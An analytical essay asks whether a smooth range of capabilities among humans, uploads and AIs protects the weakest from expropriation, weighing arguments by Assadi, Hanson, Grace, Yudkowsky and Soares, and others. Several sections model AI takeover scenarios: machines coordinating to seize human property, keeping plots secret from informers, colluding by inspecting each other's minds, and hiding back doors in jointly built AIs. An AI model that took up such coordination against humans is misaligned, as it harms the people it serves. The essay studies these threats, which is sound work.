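# Does a smooth range of capabilities protect the weakest agents from expropriation?

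## The question and the two opposing answers

A capability gradient is a population whose members, at one moment, range from weak to strong with no large gap between neighbours. Such populations matter to writers on the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) because there may be many kinds of agents between humans and vastly superhuman machines, including humans with augmented brains, uploads (software copies of human brains), and older or smaller AIs that keep running after better ones appear. On one view, these intermediate agents would make it hard for the strongest to rob the weakest, while on the opposing view they would take part in the robbery.

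Suppose that in 2100, humans live on income from the land and company shares they own, while machines do all the work. The machines come in three grades. A machines are somewhat more capable than humans, B machines are more capable than A, and C machines are so capable that they could take everything the humans own. Most of this scenario comes from *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Daniel Filan, 2026), a podcast interview with a writer who wants AIs to have property rights. The question is whether the C machines would take the humans' property, and what the A and B machines would do while C decides.

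Expropriation means taking property without consent or adequate payment. A group of machines that seizes a farm expropriates the farmer, and so does a legislature that raises the land tax until human owners have to sell. Expropriation can be total or partial, and a population that reliably prevents total expropriation might still let stronger agents take a third of weaker agents' property.

The humans in this scenario are rentiers, owners who live on property and supply no labour that others need, which makes them unusually exposed. Katja Grace suggests in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* that, at first glance, creatures with the power to take humans' property would do so when its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the humans might produce with it. If an estate is worth 100 and stealing it costs 20, an owner who would produce 90 with it is safe under this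 rule, but one who would produce nothing is not. In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, and retirees are also rentiers.

Removing the A and B machines leaves roughly the situation that Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein analyse in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, with humans on one side and AIs on the other. They find that today's law puts the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each does better by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though the fight would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue. The question about gradients is instead whether adding agents between the two ends, with the ends held fixed, would make the weakest better or worse off.

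A group of robbers also has to agree on whom to rob. A focal point is an outcome that people settle on without talking, because each expects the others to pick it. Two people who have to meet in a strange town and cannot phone each other will probably both try the main railway station. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi treats "everyone keeps what they own" as a focal point. "Machines keep what they own and humans don't" is a possible rival. Each robber would then expect the others to stop at the visible line between humans and machines.

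### Time, spread and power

People tend to confuse how slowly AI improves over the years, how widely abilities range at one moment, and how widely power ranges. Assadi links the first two. He thinks a slower takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) will make it easier to bring AIs into the existing property system. He contrasts a sharply bounded society of AIs that suddenly meets humanity with a variety of AIs that develop gradually inside mixed organisations. But a world can have gradual development without variety, or the reverse.

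If the best AI doubles in ability every year and every operator switches to the newest version within a week, the best AI after six years is 64 times as able as the first one, without any sudden leap. Yet on almost any day, the population consists of humans and many identical machines, with a gap in ability between them. So progress can be smooth over time without producing a smooth range of abilities at any given time. Conversely, a takeoff lasting a few months could fill the gap if every version along the way stayed in operation. Intermediate agents come from old systems that survive, small systems that remain useful, and humans who are upgraded. Slow progress may help with all of these, but it doesn't guarantee any of them.

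A gradient does not narrow the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. If there are eleven grades, each 1.5 times as able as the one below, no agent is dramatically outclassed by its neighbour, but the top grade is about 58 times as able as the bottom one (1.5 to the tenth power). A hundred steps of roughly 4 percent each would cover the same range. Neighbours would then be almost indistinguishable, but the weakest agents would still face others about 58 times as able. Any protection a gradient gives must therefore come from what the agents in the middle do.

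The arithmetic also works only if ability is a single quantity, which it may not be. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguishes a mind that only thinks faster than a human from one that is better in some deeper way, and doubts that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would add up to any human insight. If he is right, a population could form a smooth range when ranked by speed and still contain a gap between kinds of mind, and that gap would be a good candidate for a dividing line.

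Bill Hibbard, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, warns that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society and could reverse the trend toward social equality. Greater ability could plausibly lead to higher standing, but power also depends on who controls land, chips, weapons and votes, and on how many copies of itself an agent can run. If the C machines held nearly all the chips, there would be a sharp gap in power between them and everyone else, even if the population had a smooth range of abilities. If human owners kept control of the chips, a very able machine might need their permission to act.

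### The two answers

The easiest way to test the disagreement is to compare two populations that have the same weakest and strongest members. The first has nobody in between, and the second has intermediate agents filling the gap. If the protective answer is right, the weakest lose less in the second population, and if the predatory answer is right, they lose more. Losing less could mean that expropriation is rarer, smaller or later. If the intermediate agents make no difference, both answers are wrong.

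The protective answer rests on three mechanisms. One is that a gradient has no dividing line. If C machines want to rob "the weak", they have to decide where that group ends, and when the gaps are small everywhere, every cut-off looks equally arbitrary. This mechanism requires smoothness in the traits the robbers can see. A record in which the strong rob across visible breaks but leave continuous populations alone would support it, while cases of robbers picking an arbitrary line and using it successfully would count against it.

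Another possible mechanism is the fear of being next. An A machine that helps to rob the humans also helps to set a precedent, and once the humans have nothing left, A is at the bottom. Suppose A's own property is worth 100 and its share of the loot would be 5. A gains by refusing to take part only if the refusal lowers its chance of later losing everything by more than 5 percentage points. So the fear is most likely to deter agents that own a lot, stand to gain little from the robbery, and believe that their own refusal matters. An agent that expects newer models to overtake it also has more to fear than one whose rank is secure. If the mechanism is real, we should expect the agents just above the victims to be among the first to object, and to give their own safety as a reason.

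Intermediate agents may also help the weakest resist the strongest by force. If each of the eleven grades has one agent, strength follows ability, and allies can add their strengths together, the weakest agent has a strength of 1 and the strongest about 58. The ten agents below the top have about 113 between them, so together they could stop the strongest. Without the intermediate agents, the weakest would face the strongest alone. But the result depends on the size of the steps. If each grade is twice as strong as the one below, the top agent has 1,024 and all the others together have 1,023.

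It is just as sensitive to who joins whom, and the predatory answer starts from this. If the second-strongest of the original eleven agents sides with the strongest, the pair has about 96 against about 75 for the remaining nine. A strong agent that could not rob everyone below it by itself can therefore recruit a partner and reward it with a share of the loot, or just a promise to leave it alone. On this account, intermediate agents make expropriation easier because they supply the soldiers, clerks and local knowledge that the strong are short of. We would expect them to be on the winning side and to do well out of it, at least for a while.

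Agents in the middle may also rob the weak to make up for their own losses to the strong. Suppose C machines squeeze B machines by charging them rent, taxing them or driving them off good land. B machines cannot recover their losses from C, but they can take from A machines, which can then take from the humans. This can happen even if the C machines don't want the humans' property and never deal with them. Evidence for it would be a delay between the middle agents' losses to the strong and their taking from the weak.

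The last predatory mechanism is a dividing line just above the weakest agents. Filan argues against Assadi that if the A machines still do some useful work and the humans do none, the others can use the obvious division between useful and useless to cut the humans out without threatening anyone who works. Such a line only has to be easy to see and leave every member of the robbing coalition on the safe side, even if the gap in ability is small. Assadi answers that the A machines will one day be useless too. Whether they act on this depends on how far ahead they look and whether they trust the line to stay where it is.

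These mechanisms can operate at the same time. A population might be too interconnected for anyone to divide cleanly, yet still pass losses down from grade to grade until they reach the weakest agents. The fear of being next might prevent total expropriation, which sets an alarming precedent, but do very little to stop a tax that rises by one percent a year.

### Seneca's advice and Good's rule

The idea that one's own weakness is a reason to spare the weak is much older than AI. In the first century, the Roman philosopher Seneca wrote to his friend Lucilius about how a master should live with his slaves. In the letter, *On Master and Slave* (the 47th of his collected moral letters), he sums up his advice in one rule: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." An imagined reader objects that he has no master. "You are still young," Seneca answers; "perhaps you will have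 one." He reminds the reader of Hecuba, Croesus, Plato and others who became captives, and of the well-born young Romans who ended up as shepherds after the massacres in Marius's day.

His best example is Callistus. A master hung a "For Sale" ticket on Callistus and sent him to market with the good-for-nothing slaves. Seneca later saw the master standing in line at Callistus's door, shut out while others went in. Callistus had gained power by then, but he was presumably about as clever as he had been on the day of the sale.

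This reason for restraint is close to the fear of being next, but it is flawed because a Roman who falls into captivity will probably belong to someone who neither knows nor cares how he treated his own slaves. He benefits from having been kind only in a case like Callistus's, where the inferior himself rises. Between humans and machines, that would require humans who can rise, through augmentation or uploading. Seneca also argues that slaves come from the same human stock as their masters, but this does not apply to machines. He adds that slaves who could talk freely with a master used to risk their lives for him, while cruelty turns slaves into enemies. He asks for only limited protection, wanting masters to talk with their slaves and stop whipping them, but he does not tell Lucilius to free them.

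At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge credited nearly the same rule to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Vinge called it Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge had just imagined a world in which far greater minds use human-level minds as working parts, some of them only for signal processing.

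The attribution rests on Vinge's memory. He clearly recalled hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it, so in his bibliography he asks for help instead of giving a reference. The closest sources he could point to were writings on "metalaw", rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. One of the writers was the Washington lawyer Andrew Haley, who told an astronautical congress in Rome, as Time magazine reported, that we must treat beings of a different kind "as they desire to be treated". Haley's rule concerns beings that differ from us and does not involve a chain of superiors and inferiors. The passage on Good's rule is also easy to miss because it appears only in the long version of the essay. Vinge's shortened version goes straight from the human-level working parts to the claim that nobody can prevent the Singularity, his name for the arrival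 of greater-than-human intelligence.

Vinge loved the rule and called it paradoxical. He reported that most of his friends disbelieved it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". For example, an A machine that spares the humans gives up something real, and its reward would have to come from B or C. But the rule gives neither of them a reason to notice or repay what A did. The C machines have no superior, so the rule has no payoff for them unless they accept Seneca's reply and expect something stronger to come along.

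## Hanson and Grace: one law for all and no line to draw

Good's rule gives the strongest agents no reason to spare the weakest. Robin Hanson suggested one in *Prefer law to values* (2009). Very capable robots will have to live with each other, and the law that keeps the peace among them may be the same law that protects human property. This reason doesn't depend on the robots being kind or having a still stronger master.

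Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. When he asked what should happen if he turned himself into a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must above all have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the bigger picture.

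Hanson argued that someone who has to leave home and pick another country looks for a place that pays well for her skills, sells what she wants cheaply and keeps thieves in check. She doesn't look for short, sickly inhabitants or choose by how they answer survey questions about values. If she is retiring, the pay matters less, but protection from thieves matters just as much. Hanson thinks humans should approach slightly superior robots as a worker approaches a new country, and vastly superior ones as a retiree does. In both cases, humans should want capable, law-abiding robots and needn't care much what else the robots value.

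The argument depends on humans and robots sharing one law. Robots could repeal a special statute protecting humans without losing anything themselves. They would find it harder to stop applying the ordinary law of property and contract to humans alone, because they would use that law among themselves every day. However, the Portuguese will grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to protect a retiree who moves to Portugal, and robots may have no similar reason to protect humans.

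Readers of the post objected that robots would exterminate humans. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied that people could do the same to their own retirees, sick or idle rich, but don't. He argued that such a thing is hard to organise, so it is worthwhile only if the victims own enough. Success also makes the next round easier to organise, which frightens everyone who might be a victim of it. Victims with many ties to the rest of society hear of the plan early and can resist, retaliate against whoever proposed it, or suggest another group instead.

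Humans with good connections among the B machines might save themselves by suggesting the A machines as victims instead, and the A machines, if better connected, could do the same to the humans. This is an uncomfortable kind of protection. In a population with many grades of capability, everyone except the weakest has someone weaker to suggest.

Hanson's reasoning goes back to an essay about uploads, *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST* (Hanson 1994), which asked what would happen if short people revolted one night and killed all the tall people. Short people don't do this, he wrote, because blond people might be killed the week after, and because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, taxing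 them especially heavily or treating them as property. A footnote extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

Height varies smoothly, but short and tall people also marry each other, so the example cannot show whether smoothness or friendship keeps the peace. Age varies just as smoothly, yet governments easily treat people differently on either side of 65, because a round number or an existing legal category is enough to draw a line. But if a government seized the savings of everyone over 70, people of 68 would be terrified, because they could see that it might easily lower the threshold. Robbers can therefore draw a line at many points on a smooth range, but they can credibly promise to stop at few of them.

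### Retirees among the uploads

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied the argument to an economy in which uploads, which he calls ems, do nearly all the work. Ordinary humans live far from the upload cities, on income from land, shares and patents. As a group they start out rich, because they owned everything the upload economy grew from. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said the typical upload would run at 1,000 times human speed, within a wide range, and the whole era might last a year or two of calendar time. An upload can work for about a century of its own time before it has to retire to a slower speed.

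Retired uploads are in a similar position to the ageing Portuguese. Hanson concedes that uploads don't expect to become human, but their own retirees are vulnerable in similar ways, and a robbery of idle humans might extend to idle uploads. He thinks it is reasonable to hope that uploads will be reluctant to expropriate humans if both rely on the same or closely linked legal, financial and political systems, and if uploads keep many direct social ties to humans.

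Humans and fast uploads would find it hard to keep up social ties. To an upload running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour's conversation with a human would feel like about six weeks. Slower uploads could link the two, since a human might know a retired upload who knows a faster one. A range of speeds would therefore connect humans to the fastest uploads better than two speeds with nothing between them. But a chain of friendships may do little for humans whom the fastest uploads have never met.

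The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), objected that the peace would have to last for a very long time as the uploads experience it. He calculated that even if each generation of uploads has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40 percent. This implies about 100 upload generations in a calendar year (1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39). At Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, a calendar year holds 40 generations. The risk is then 18 percent over one year and 33 percent over two, which is still very high for a human who planned to live off dividends for another forty years.

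In an exchange on Econlib, Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what might happen after the upload era. Caplan replied that guarantees were irrelevant, and asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why.

Its weak spot is the assumption that every generation carries the same risk. If each peaceful generation of uploads signs more contracts and buys more shares alongside humans, robbery becomes more disruptive and the risk should fall. If the risk halves with each generation, the total never reaches 1 percent, however fast the uploads run. If uploads instead lose touch with humans as the generations pass, the risk climbs and Caplan's estimate is too low. He is right, though, that a legal order's durability has to be measured in time as experienced by those who could overturn it. An order that would last 5,000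 years among humans would last five if its members ran 1,000 times as fast.

Caplan doesn't expect the massacre, because he thinks people would choose docile brains to copy. In another post for Econlib (2016), he says the outcome depends on the AIs' psychology. Robot-like AIs would leave humans in charge, while human-like ones would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them.

### Law as a promise to take the victim's side

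Katja Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely. She expected law to protect humans while AI was about as weak as they were, but not once it was far stronger. In her essay, she explains why she somewhat changed her mind. A simple comparison of what an AI would gain and lose by looting involves one powerful AI and one person. Grace asks what changes when there are many of each.

Where no agent is stronger than all the others combined and there is no law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The fighting does the group as a whole more harm than good, but it continues because whichever coalition is strongest at the moment gains by robbing others. In Grace's account, law stops this because a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict, so a bully has to face a group that can defeat it.

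Grace uses "law" only for rules that serve this purpose. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, she would call that breaking the law, because a new coalition would be trying to split off from the old one. So her argument covers expropriation by statute as well as by force.

Anyone who wants to break the commitment needs the holders of a majority of power to switch sides at the same time. The plotters have to spread the idea without reaching anyone who will report them, and the people they approach risk punishment just for keeping quiet. If each recruit has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot, a plot with 10 recruits stays secret about 90 percent of the time, one with 100 about 37 percent, and one with 500 less than 1 percent.

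The number of recruits the plotters need depends on how many agents share the power at the top. Grace notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined will have less trouble organising a takeover than millions of people would. In the earlier example of eleven agents, the top two have a majority. With a thousand agents in each grade, the ratios stay the same, but a majority takes at least 1,700 agents. Grace is therefore not worried if many agents are powerless, as long as enough powerful ones uphold the law.

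The number of machines can overstate the number of independent agents, because machines can be copies. In an online forum debate about AI and property, one participant pointed out that AIs may turn out to be instances of a few scheming models, and that these instances would share goals and collude easily. If two models account for all 1,700 machines, the plot again has only two members. Hanson himself expects that clans of copied uploads may form coalitions even more effectively than family clans do today.

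Grace's other protection is the fear of being next, which deters even agents who could join a robbery without risking punishment. After a successful robbery, each winner expects the others to be readier to join the next attempt, and so has more reason to join it too. Some agents may be strong enough to feel safe, but that helps a robbery's organisers only if those agents hold most of the power.

Grace worries that human societies are peaceful partly because of compassion and conformity, which machines might lack. The safety of left-handed people is poor evidence that law protects people, since few would want to rob them anyway. Criminals, hated minorities and the dead provide better evidence, because many people would happily rob them. Grace thinks these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but admits that she hasn't looked into it extensively. Conformity could either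 help keep the peace or undermine it, since it discourages people from being the first to defect but encourages them to follow once others have.

A clean division in society weakens both protections. Plotters no longer have to discuss whom to rob, because everyone on the strong side can guess whom the others would choose, and it is hard to punish people for guessing. The robbery also sets a weaker precedent. If no other line is as obvious, the winners can treat it as a special case and a good place to stop, as lay princes in Germany could when they took the Church's lands in 1803. Grace concludes that humans might be better off with a vast range of robots and robot-human amalgams, which would obscure the line. Trade and friendship would help in the same way. It would be terrible to build in a division from the start by giving the groups different laws or entirely separate systems.

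Humans may well draw that line themselves before any machine can use it. Hanson's students wanted to take away his privileges if he became a robot. Caplan, in a later post for Econlib (2016), expects that most people would not see uploads as human and that their laws would reflect that view. Until lawmakers grant AIs the rights that Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose, which corporations already have, the law contains the division that Grace warns against.

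### A robbery among a hundred agents

Grace's argument is easier to check with numbers. Suppose there are a hundred agents, and each joins a robbery only if it expects agents with more than half of all power to join and is at least 90 percent sure that it will not be among the victims.

In the first population, 30 agents are humans and the other 70 are far more capable machines, with nobody in between. All hundred have equal power. Someone proposes robbing the weak. Every machine understands the proposal the same way, knows it is safe, and knows that the other machines know this too. So all the machines, which together hold 70 percent of the power, join without any secret recruiting.

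In the second population, abilities rise evenly from the weakest agent to the strongest. "The weak" could mean the bottom 10, the bottom 90 or anything in between, and each agent thinks all these cut-offs equally likely. An agent in the middle has an even chance of being a victim. Only the top 18 are 90 percent sure of their safety, and if all agents have equal power, those 18 hold 18 percent of the total. Each of them can work this out, so even they don't join in the expropriation.

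So far Grace is right. But agents who differ in ability will probably differ in power as well, and then the same 18 agents count for more:

| Each agent's power compared with the one below | Strongest compared with weakest | Share of power held by the top 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 time | 18% |
| 2% more | 7 times | 35% |
| 4% more | 49 times | 52% |
| 7% more | 811 times | 70% |

At steps of 4 percent, the agents who feel safe already have a majority of power, so the robbery goes ahead even though the population has no visible gap. Smoothness therefore blocks the robbery only while the agents near the top lack a majority. Once they have one, the weak have to rely on the precedent. The 18 winners also form a smooth range, and the lowest of them may notice that it is now one of the weak.

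### Hens, mice and minds open to inspection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think the machines could easily agree on a rule that leaves humans out. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they first question whether there would be a society of AIs. One AI might get so far ahead that it controls the whole world, or several might merge or build a single successor to represent them all. They consider this hard to predict, and go on to suppose that many AIs coexist under something like the rule of law.

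Two such AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that humans did not respect the property of dodos or, until relatively recently, that of humans from other cultures. An AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation as a thief among other AIs either, just as you would not consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn.

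If they are right, robbing humans would not set the precedent Grace describes, because the A machines would see it as farming. But the man in the example owns the hen. If he took eggs from a neighbour's barn, he would be a thief, although the hen would be no worse off. Hanson wants humans to share financial institutions with machines, so that machines have claims on what humans own, as lenders, tenants and fellow shareholders. An AI that seized a human's shares might then alarm every AI with shares in the same company.

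Hens have also never held legal title to anything, whereas humans would start out as owners. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection by imagining a city whose founders put mice in charge. By law, the mice own most of the property, and the human inhabitants must obey whatever the mice decide by running over a board with options written on it. Anyone can predict that the humans will end up with almost all the power, even if the day of the revolution is unpredictable.

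The city has no intermediate agents, and it isn't obvious that adding some would protect the mice. If the founders also gave property to rats, dogs and chimpanzees, nobody would expect the chimpanzees to defend the mice. Real animals form a long gradient of ability, yet humans draw the line at their own species. That line is easy to draw because the hominins that once filled the gap between apes and humans are extinct, and no other animal enforces property law. Grace's range of robots would protect its weakest members better only if it had no gap at the human end and its middle members had real power.

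Yudkowsky and Soares also make a technical argument about how hard plotting would be. AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty. If that proves hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both sides trust. Humans could not take part, because they could not propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from a swindle. There may be a natural cluster of minds that can spot swindlers, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humans belong to it.

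Filan similarly argues that developers today can log an AI's training data and look at all of its artificial neurons, which nobody can do with a human. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, argues more broadly that people need rules because they process limited information, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law.

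Mind-reading would make plots safer for the plotters. If it cut the chance that each recruit reports the plot from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, a plot with 500 recruits would have a 95 percent chance of staying secret. But an AI that opens its mind to prove its honesty also exposes any plot it has joined, so the same technology could help the police. The result depends on who can inspect whom and whether the plotters control the inspections.

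### Amazon and the ice cream seller

Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than modern humans, but doubts that their coordination problems will vanish. Even perfectly rational agents fail to reach good bargains when they can't prove how strong they are without giving away an advantage, or when they can't bind their future selves. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so showing another AI one's own workings would not solve these problems. If AIs jointly built a third AI, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly.

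An A machine that cannot find C's back door is, much like a human, outside the cluster of minds that can spot swindlers, and B may be a borderline case. The edge of the cluster then falls somewhere among the machines, where nobody can see it clearly. This is why Assadi thinks that a rule such as "only the skilled coordinators keep their property" becomes harder to use when there are many kinds of AIs with different levels of skill, because too many of them would be unsure whether they qualified.

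His everyday example is a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon has sophisticated legal devices, internal software and procedures for directing hundreds of thousands of people. The ice cream seller has none of these, yet he is safe from expropriation. The example fits the protective answer well, because firms come in every size between the two and there is no obvious line between firms that have rights and firms that don't.

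It is weaker evidence about what Amazon would do if it could change the rules. The seller relies on police and courts that Amazon does not control, and Amazon has little use for his cart. He is also human, like Amazon's shareholders, managers and customers. Any rule that allowed companies to rob people who are bad at coordinating would threaten most of them in their private lives. C machines might not have private lives.

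### When humans differ in kind

Variation in skill makes it harder to divide agents by skill, but it does much less to stop a division by what they are made of, since a machine that coordinates badly is still visibly a machine. Assadi replies that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that the fighting might instead be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a more obvious split.

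A participant in the forum debate supported the objection with the example of racial slavery. White Americans held Black people as slaves for generations while enjoying secure property and the rule of law among themselves. This required enough force and a marker that let them act together without turning on each other. The objector sees an equally clear marker between AIs and humans. An opponent replied that alliances don't follow likeness so neatly, since white Germans fought white Englishmen and both looked for allies among more distant peoples. That describes wars between states fairly well, but it doesn't explain why slavery lasted so long. The poorest white farmer could be confident that no court would enslave him, because slavery was based on ancestry rather than wealth or ability.

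Slavery also tests Grace's hope that amalgams would obscure the line. Colonial America soon had people of mixed ancestry, whose status might have been unclear. In 1662 Virginia's assembly enacted that a child would be slave or free depending on its mother's status. This rule replaced a matter of degree with a yes-or-no question. Legislators could classify uploads and augmented humans just as sharply, for example by whether a mind runs on a chip.

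A smooth range of ability does little to protect the weakest agents once such a marker exists. Suppose the hundred agents have equal power and evenly rising abilities, but the bottom 30 are visibly human and the other 70 are visibly machines. The strongest human is almost as able as the weakest machine, but all 70 machines are still certain they would be safe under "rob the humans", as in the population with a gap.

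Variety among the machines could make matters worse for humans. An A machine fears the precedent of robbing humans more easily if it can picture where the next line would be drawn. If machines come in a few distinct makes, it can picture last year's models being robbed next. But if machines differ only by small degrees, the line between humans and machines is the only clear one, and by Grace's reasoning that is where robbers can most credibly stop. A sharp break between humans and machines, with a smooth range of machines above it, may therefore be the worst arrangement for humans, unless the machines fear their own obsolescence enough to worry without seeing a line.

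Ties between people can offer some protection even across a visible line. When the Nazi government began killing people with severe mental illnesses and disabilities, their families objected, though the regime had no plans to kill the families themselves. Their objections gave only partial protection, because the killing continued less openly.

Mixed agents, who straddle the line between human and machine, could do more if they had enough power. If humans hold 30 percent of all power and mixed agents hold 10, the agents who are clearly machines still have a majority, with 60 percent. Mixed agents would need at least 20 percent to prevent that, or 49 percent if plain humans hold only 1. Uploads are perhaps the best candidates, since Filan counts an upload as human and agrees that it would share many of an AI's technical advantages. But machines planning to expropriate humans would have good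 reason to offer to count uploads as machines, and the uploads would have to refuse.

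## Assadi's proposal: AIs that own property and fear being next

An upload that agreed to count as a machine could own nothing under today's law. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out that the law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can hold or transfer assets. Guive Assadi proposes letting AIs refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. He expects AIs that own property to defend everyone's property, including that of humans who no longer do anything useful.

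Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, from February 2026, Filan questioned him closely on nearly every step of the argument. Assadi said that rights should go to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, and that Claude 4.5 Opus, then a recent model, was not one of them. Under his proposal, humans would go on owning everything except the AIs.

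An AI without property has, as Assadi puts it, "nothing to lose but its chains". *Against Coercion* (2026) makes the related argument that AIs have a reason to plot a takeover if humans force them to fake agreement with human values and deny them the right to apply those values to themselves. An AI with savings and tenants would have a reason to fear being next, since it would lose them if property rights became weak.

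Assadi also expects wages to make AIs safer. A company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over its pay, so companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that want to do so. Filan objected that the danger of a revolt already gives companies a reason to build such AIs. Assadi answered that a company bears only part of that danger. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, someone compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which may be profitable for the farmer but endangers the neighbours.

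The two benefits conflict, because an AI that gives away everything it earns has no savings to worry about. Filan made a similar point, that a company that can make its AIs hand over their wages can presumably make them leave humans alone too. Assadi replied that the values of later AIs will drift away from those of the first ones, and that property rights are meant for that later period. But the fear can exist by then only if some AIs have been keeping their money. His suggested compromise, in which a company takes a share of less than 100 percent in its AI, would at least let AIs keep some of what they earn.

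### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at roughly 1 trillion dollars, excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property. People in Wyoming would wonder whether they were next. Even people who felt safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

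The trillion comes to about 3,000 dollars for each person in the other states, and few people would put their house at risk for that. So Alaska is an example of people holding back when they would gain little. Alaskans also closely resemble the people who would be taking their property. Filan said that he was in much the same position as an Alaskan, whereas very capable AIs would not be in the position of humans who produce nothing.

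Assadi uses War Communism as an example of what happens when the fear comes true. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned the peasants' produce and eliminated private trade. Lenin expected Russia to become the greatest state in the world within half a year. According to figures Assadi gave Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

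It is hard to tell how much of this the confiscations caused, since Russia had just come out of a world war and was fighting a civil war. A bigger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it, so people whose work the country needed lost their reason to work. Humans in 2100 don't work, so robbing them would reduce output only if it frightened the machines. Assadi has to show that it would.

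Assadi also does not think that respect for property comes from human nature, which AIs might lack. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers make skilled hunters share their kills through ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder. If property solves a coordination problem and is not an instinct, AIs could adopt it too. But the hunter-gatherer societies Boehm describes were stable while regularly taking from their ablest members, so agents can also settle on arrangements without secure property.

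### Human workers or frightened machines

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs much the same rights, but for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they model humans and AIs as players who can attack each other or trade. Attacking a peaceful opponent earns the attacker 5,000, a mutual attack earns each side 1,000, and honouring one small contract earns each side 3. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned more than it would have from a successful attack.

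The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing a future gain less than a present one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just require more contracts, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each contract is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 (3 divided by 0.0006). With any steeper discount, attacking yields more than trading, however long the trade lasts. Two sides that sign a contract every day can therefore discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still prefer peace, but if they sign only one a year, the limit is about 0.06 percent a year.

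AIs must also want something that humans can supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs may become better than humans at every task, but argue that AIs could still gain from trading with humans because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour gives up 500 dollars by doing them, so she gains by paying a slower accountant 300 dollars. For the same reason, an AI that is short of chips might hire humans to look after its servers and use its computing power for something it values more. An AI that is short of energy would not hire them, because humans need energy too. Salib and Goldstein write that the rights no longer make humans safe once human labour has no value to AIs.

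That could happen even if comparative advantage still holds in theory. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that wages might be too low for a human to live on, or that explaining a job to a human might cost an AI more than doing it itself. Salib agreed that both were possible.

Assadi's argument doesn't require human labour. Humans can live entirely off their property, because the AIs protect them to keep property secure in general. But his argument does require many AIs with reasons to fear each other. Salib and Goldstein's model has only two players and would work equally well if all AIs were identical. Assadi relies on intermediate agents to protect humans from expropriation, where Salib and Goldstein rely on human labour.

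### The machines that will retire

Filan's line between the useful and the useless would protect the A machines only for a while. Assadi told him that "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is a bad norm for anyone who plans to retire. The machines will probably stop being useful one day and still own what they have saved, he said, which would put them in exactly the humans' position under a rule they had helped to make.

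This reply fails if the line is drawn between humans and machines, since a machine can't become human. It also fails against a rule that protects only what owners have earned themselves. By 2100, many humans will be living on inherited property, while an A machine that never dies could live on savings from its own wages, so it could support the rule and still retire in comfort. The rule would be hard to apply, though. If the machine had bought its shares from a human heir, a court that cancelled the heir's title would cast doubt on the machine's title as well.

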